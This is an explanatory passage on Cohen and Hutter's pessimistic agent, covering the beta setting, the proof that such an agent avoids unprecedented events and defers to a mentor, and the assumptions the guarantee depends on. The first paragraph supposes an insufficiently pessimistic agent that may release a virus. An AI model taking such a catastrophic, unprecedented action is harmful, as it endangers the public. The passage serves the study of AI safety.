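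The designer sets how pessimistic the agent is by choosing β. The agent considers its models in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches β. With β at 0.99, the agent ignores the second model and may release the virus. If β is raised to 0.9995, the agent has to include the second model, so the worst-case reward for releasing the virus is zero from then on, and the agent will choose another action or ask the mentor.

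Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never causing an unprecedented event. The designer doesn't have to list the dangerous events in advance. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help falls towards zero. The safety guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime instead of a single hour or episode, which suits harm that can happen only once.

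The proof requires the agent's set of models to include a correct description of the world. The set must also include pessimistic versions like the second model above, with enough probability for β to capture them. This limits the guarantee to events simple enough for such models to represent. The agent is also a mathematical ideal, and following its rule exactly would take far more computing power than anyone has.

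The mentor must also be safe. If the mentor causes a disaster, the event has a precedent and the guarantee no longer covers it. Wars and pandemics already have precedents. The agent would also avoid beneficial actions that have no precedent, such as giving someone a new kind of vaccine, unless the mentor took them first.

As with any safety argument, the real probability of catastrophe includes the chance that these assumptions are false. If that chance is 1%, and the agent would then have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 0.1%, however small the designer makes δ.
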